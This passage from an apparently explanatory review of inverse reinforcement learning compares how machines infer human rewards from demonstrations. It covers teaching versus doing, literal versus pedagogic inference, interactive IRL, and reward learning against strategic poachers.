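The test of the rule uses a grid on which a simulated person steers a robot from the middle of the map for half of the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and acts on the rewards it inferred by maximum-entropy IRL. In the example shown, the demonstrator who ignores the learner goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The teaching demonstrator visits both areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the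 robot lost less reward after teaching demonstrations, and its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones.

The loss also depended on how much noise the robot expected in the person's behaviour. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from any path. One that expected near-perfect behaviour was also hard to teach, because many reward functions then predict the same path and the person cannot signal which is right. The loss was lowest between these extremes. The experiment used simulated people, so it shows that teaching would help such a robot, but not that real people would teach this way.

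In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested real people. Their model of a teacher borrows from research on how people teach concepts by example. The examples 2, 18 and 202 would help a beginner see that the concept is even numbers, but 2, 2 and 2 would not. Likewise, a good teacher chooses a path that fits the true reward function but fits the alternatives badly.

In their first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who would see their moves but didn't know the goal, did afterwards. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people with a partner took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people without one. Neither group needed that route to reach the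 goal. People with a partner also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

The second experiment, with another 60 people, made the lesson harder. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or made the person lose 2 points for stepping on it. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it to a learner, and who also earned the points that learner later won, wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes people are just doing the task. It recovered the tile values more accurately from the people who were showing it.

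So people do teach when they have something to gain from it, and a machine can learn more from their lessons even if it mistakes them for ordinary behaviour. But these participants could teach without losing points, by looping over safe tiles, whereas the house-hater would lose 0.9 by walking home and back to teach. The participants also knew which tiles were safe because the experimenters had told them. People with vaguer or more complicated preferences may not know what to demonstrate.

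### What a lesson in one environment leaves out

Amin and colleagues object that the CIRL paper considers only a single environment, so the usual ambiguity about rewards remains. The paperclip example shows this. People with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4 both make two staples, even when they are teaching. This does no harm as long as the machine has only its original three options, since 90 staples are best for both. But if the machine later gains the option of making 75 staples and 30 paperclips, that batch is worth 57 to the person with θ = 0.4, compared with 54 for 90 staples. To the person with θ = 0.1, it is worth 70.5, compared with 81. The machine can't tell the two people apart from the earlier lesson, so it would go on making 90 staples for both.

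The person had no reason to teach this distinction, because at the time it made no difference to their reward. An assistance game rewards people only for resolving ambiguity that matters within the game. They also could not easily have covered every future option in advance, since one turn gives them only three possible messages.

With more turns, a person and a machine that had agreed on a code could use a sequence of staples and paperclips to spell out θ to as many decimal places as they liked. They would have to agree on the code beforehand, because the machine could not work it out from the demonstration alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of policies as the one the players would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the person learned their own preference. They acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan, and they leave how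 two independent players arrive at matching policies to later work.

Amin and colleagues suggest combining assistance games with their method, so that people can teach the machine and it also encounters them in several tasks.

### When the machine expects a lesson

If people teach, it seems natural to build machines that assume they are being taught. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when such a machine learns from someone who is not teaching. They call a person who acts in isolation *literal*. A machine is also *literal* if it assumes the person acts this way, and *pedagogic* if it assumes the person is teaching.

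Their example is a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to infer from a person's route whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees somebody use the pavement. A literal robot lowers its probability that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only walking to work, the pedagogic robot has become certain that the grass is forbidden on weak evidence. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, and takes a teacher for an ordinary walker, ends up less certain than it could have been.

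Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where person and machine share a payoff, a machine that mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. The proof starts with a literal person and a literal machine. Replacing the machine with a pedagogic one, which assumes it is being taught, can't raise the payoff, because the literal machine is already the best reply to a literal person. Replacing the person with a teacher can't lower the payoff, because their definition of a teacher requires that teaching do at least as well with a literal machine as ordinary behaviour does. The proof therefore holds even when the teaching is clumsy, as long as it is no worse than not teaching.

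They then ran both machines on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment to see how well each could identify the true reward function out of eight. As predicted, the pedagogic machine did significantly worse on ordinary behaviour than the literal machine did on lessons. Surprisingly, the pedagogic machine also did slightly worse than the literal one on demonstrations from people who had been asked to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pedagogic machine should have had a clear advantage, since it used a leading cognitive science model of teaching with parameters chosen to match these people.

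Part of the explanation may be that many of the people asked to teach didn't do so in the way the pedagogic model assumes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic machine's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%. That still left it ahead of the literal machine, whose accuracy hardly changed, so people must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

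A mixture of the two models predicted the participants' moves far better than either alone, but a machine that used the mixture was no better at identifying the reward function. Milli and Dragan construct a small case where one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but gives a lower probability to the true objectives behind it. Shah and colleagues found the same gap between predicting people and understanding them when they trained planners without normative assumptions.

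Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic machine on different grounds. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small structure, and each has one block left to place. The person wants either a step, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tower, which needs one at the side and one on top. A person working alone would have to start at the side to build the step, but could start in either place to build the tower.

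Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the step. If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot raises this to only 1/3, because people who want the tower also do that half the time. It then puts its own block on top, completing the tower. If the person starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes the tower. Either way, a person who wants the step can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*, and show that assuming a more rational person does not raise it. In this game, the person can't get the step whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below 1/3.

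A pedagogic robot infers that a person who puts a block at the side wants the step, because someone who wanted the tower would have started on top to leave no doubt. Starting on top is just as good a way to build a tower, so the person loses nothing by signalling this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by using it (Theorem 1).

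Those conditions are demanding. In the paperclip game, for example, the person with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 of reward to send the signal, and there were only three actions for infinitely many possible preferences. The signal in the block game also depends on the robot sometimes making mistakes. Starting on top is better for the tower only because a slightly noisy literal robot is less likely to misplace its block when it is sure of the goal. If that robot never made mistakes, both starts would lead to the tower and the person would have no reason to prefer one. The theorem deals with this by letting the person become perfectly rational first, so that even a tiny advantage decides the choice.

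The two papers seem to disagree about whether machines should expect teaching, but the block game is consistent with both. With the robot's 20% as the true share of people who want the step, we can calculate how often each pairing builds the right shape:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching person | 80% | 100% |

The pairings rank in the order that Milli and Dragan prove, with the literal person and the pedagogic robot last. Half of the literal people who want a tower happen to start at the side, and the pedagogic robot builds them a step. But the 80% of people who get the right shape from the literal robot are all people who wanted a tower. Those who wanted a step don't get one and have no way to correct the robot. With the pedagogic robot, everyone can get the shape they want once they know which start leads to it.

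Milli and Dragan measure how well a machine does with people as they already behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead ask what people could achieve with it, and argue that a pedagogic machine gives people more control over the outcome because it responds more to what they do, even when its model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for the block game, but the extra control helps only people who notice how the robot responds and adapt. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method in simulation, without human participants, so whether people would adapt is unknown.

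In this game, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of the people teach. If 70% teach, as Milli and Dragan estimated for a different task, it would build the right shape 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the literal robot. Their simulation gave the pedagogic robot a similar advantage, but the real demonstrations did not. Without evidence from the people who will use the robot, a literal reading is the safer default if it only watches. A pedagogic robot is easier to justify where people get repeated practice with it and can easily see and undo a wrong guess.

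### Machines that take part

When a person teaches, they have to remove the ambiguity themselves. A machine that acts while it is learning can remove some of it instead. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the machine announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the person responds with whatever then earns the most reward. The person isn't trying to teach, but the machine's policy is part of their surroundings, so each new policy puts them in a new environment.

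A machine that controls the café door, for example, could lock it for a day to find out whether the person's second choice is the park or home. If the café gives them a reward of 1 and the second choice gives 0.9, they lose about 0.1 per step during the experiment, and the machine has to weigh that loss against the value of knowing what to do if the café ever closes.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the machine can create any environment and the person responds perfectly, some policy of the machine's will draw out a response that identifies the reward function up to scale and an added constant (Theorem 2). The machine can't choose this policy in advance because it depends on the unknown rewards, but it can use the result to check a guess in one episode. When the machine lacks such complete control, their algorithm acts on a reward function that fits all the responses so far and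 updates it after each episode. Its average loss shrinks to zero provided that any reward function that leads to bad joint behaviour can also eventually be ruled out because it predicts the wrong response.

In a simulated test, the learner could unlock two doors at a time in a maze while its partner steered a cart towards three hidden rewards. A learner that saw only the response to a single initial policy continued to lose much more reward than one that varied its policy. With noisy partners, more records from the same maze layout did improve the estimates, but records from new layouts improved them far more. Noise also makes it harder for the learner to act on what it has learned, because there may no longer be one announced policy that is best from every starting point.

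The other player may not want to help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who then tries to maximise their own reward, with Boltzmann noise in their responses. The main example is a wildlife agency that plans patrols against poachers. The agency needs to know what the poachers want so it can predict how they will respond to a patrol it hasn't tried.

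A simplified version shows why watching isn't enough. Suppose a poacher values a northern site at 1 more than a southern one, and subtracts 5 times the probability of meeting a patrol from each site's value. If rangers divide their time equally, the risk is the same at both sites and cancels out, so at temperature 1 the poacher goes north 73% of the time, as would a fearless poacher with the same taste for the north. If the rangers spend 80% of their time in the north, the fearful poacher goes there only 12% of the time, while the fearless one still goes 73% of the time. Any single patrol plan yields only one frequency, which isn't enough to determine both a poacher's taste for the north and their fear of patrols.

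Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data collected under a single fixed leader policy, whichever one the leader picks, can guarantee finding a nearly optimal policy (Lemma 2). Their algorithm therefore chooses each new policy based on what the follower's response is likely to reveal. After a warm-up phase, the leader's remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/√K after K observations, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. They prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in the hardest cases. The warm-up can be very long if the follower reacts sharply to small differences in reward. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried. The guarantees cover games in which each player moves once, and Bergerault and colleagues leave games with several steps to future work.

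The follower in this model still ignores the learner in one respect, because they respond to today's patrol without considering what the rangers will infer from their behaviour. A poacher who did consider this would have a reason to mislead the rangers, perhaps by avoiding the north for a few weeks so that the patrols moved away. A shared reward makes a person's attention to the learner useful, and without one the learner may be better off if the person ignores it.
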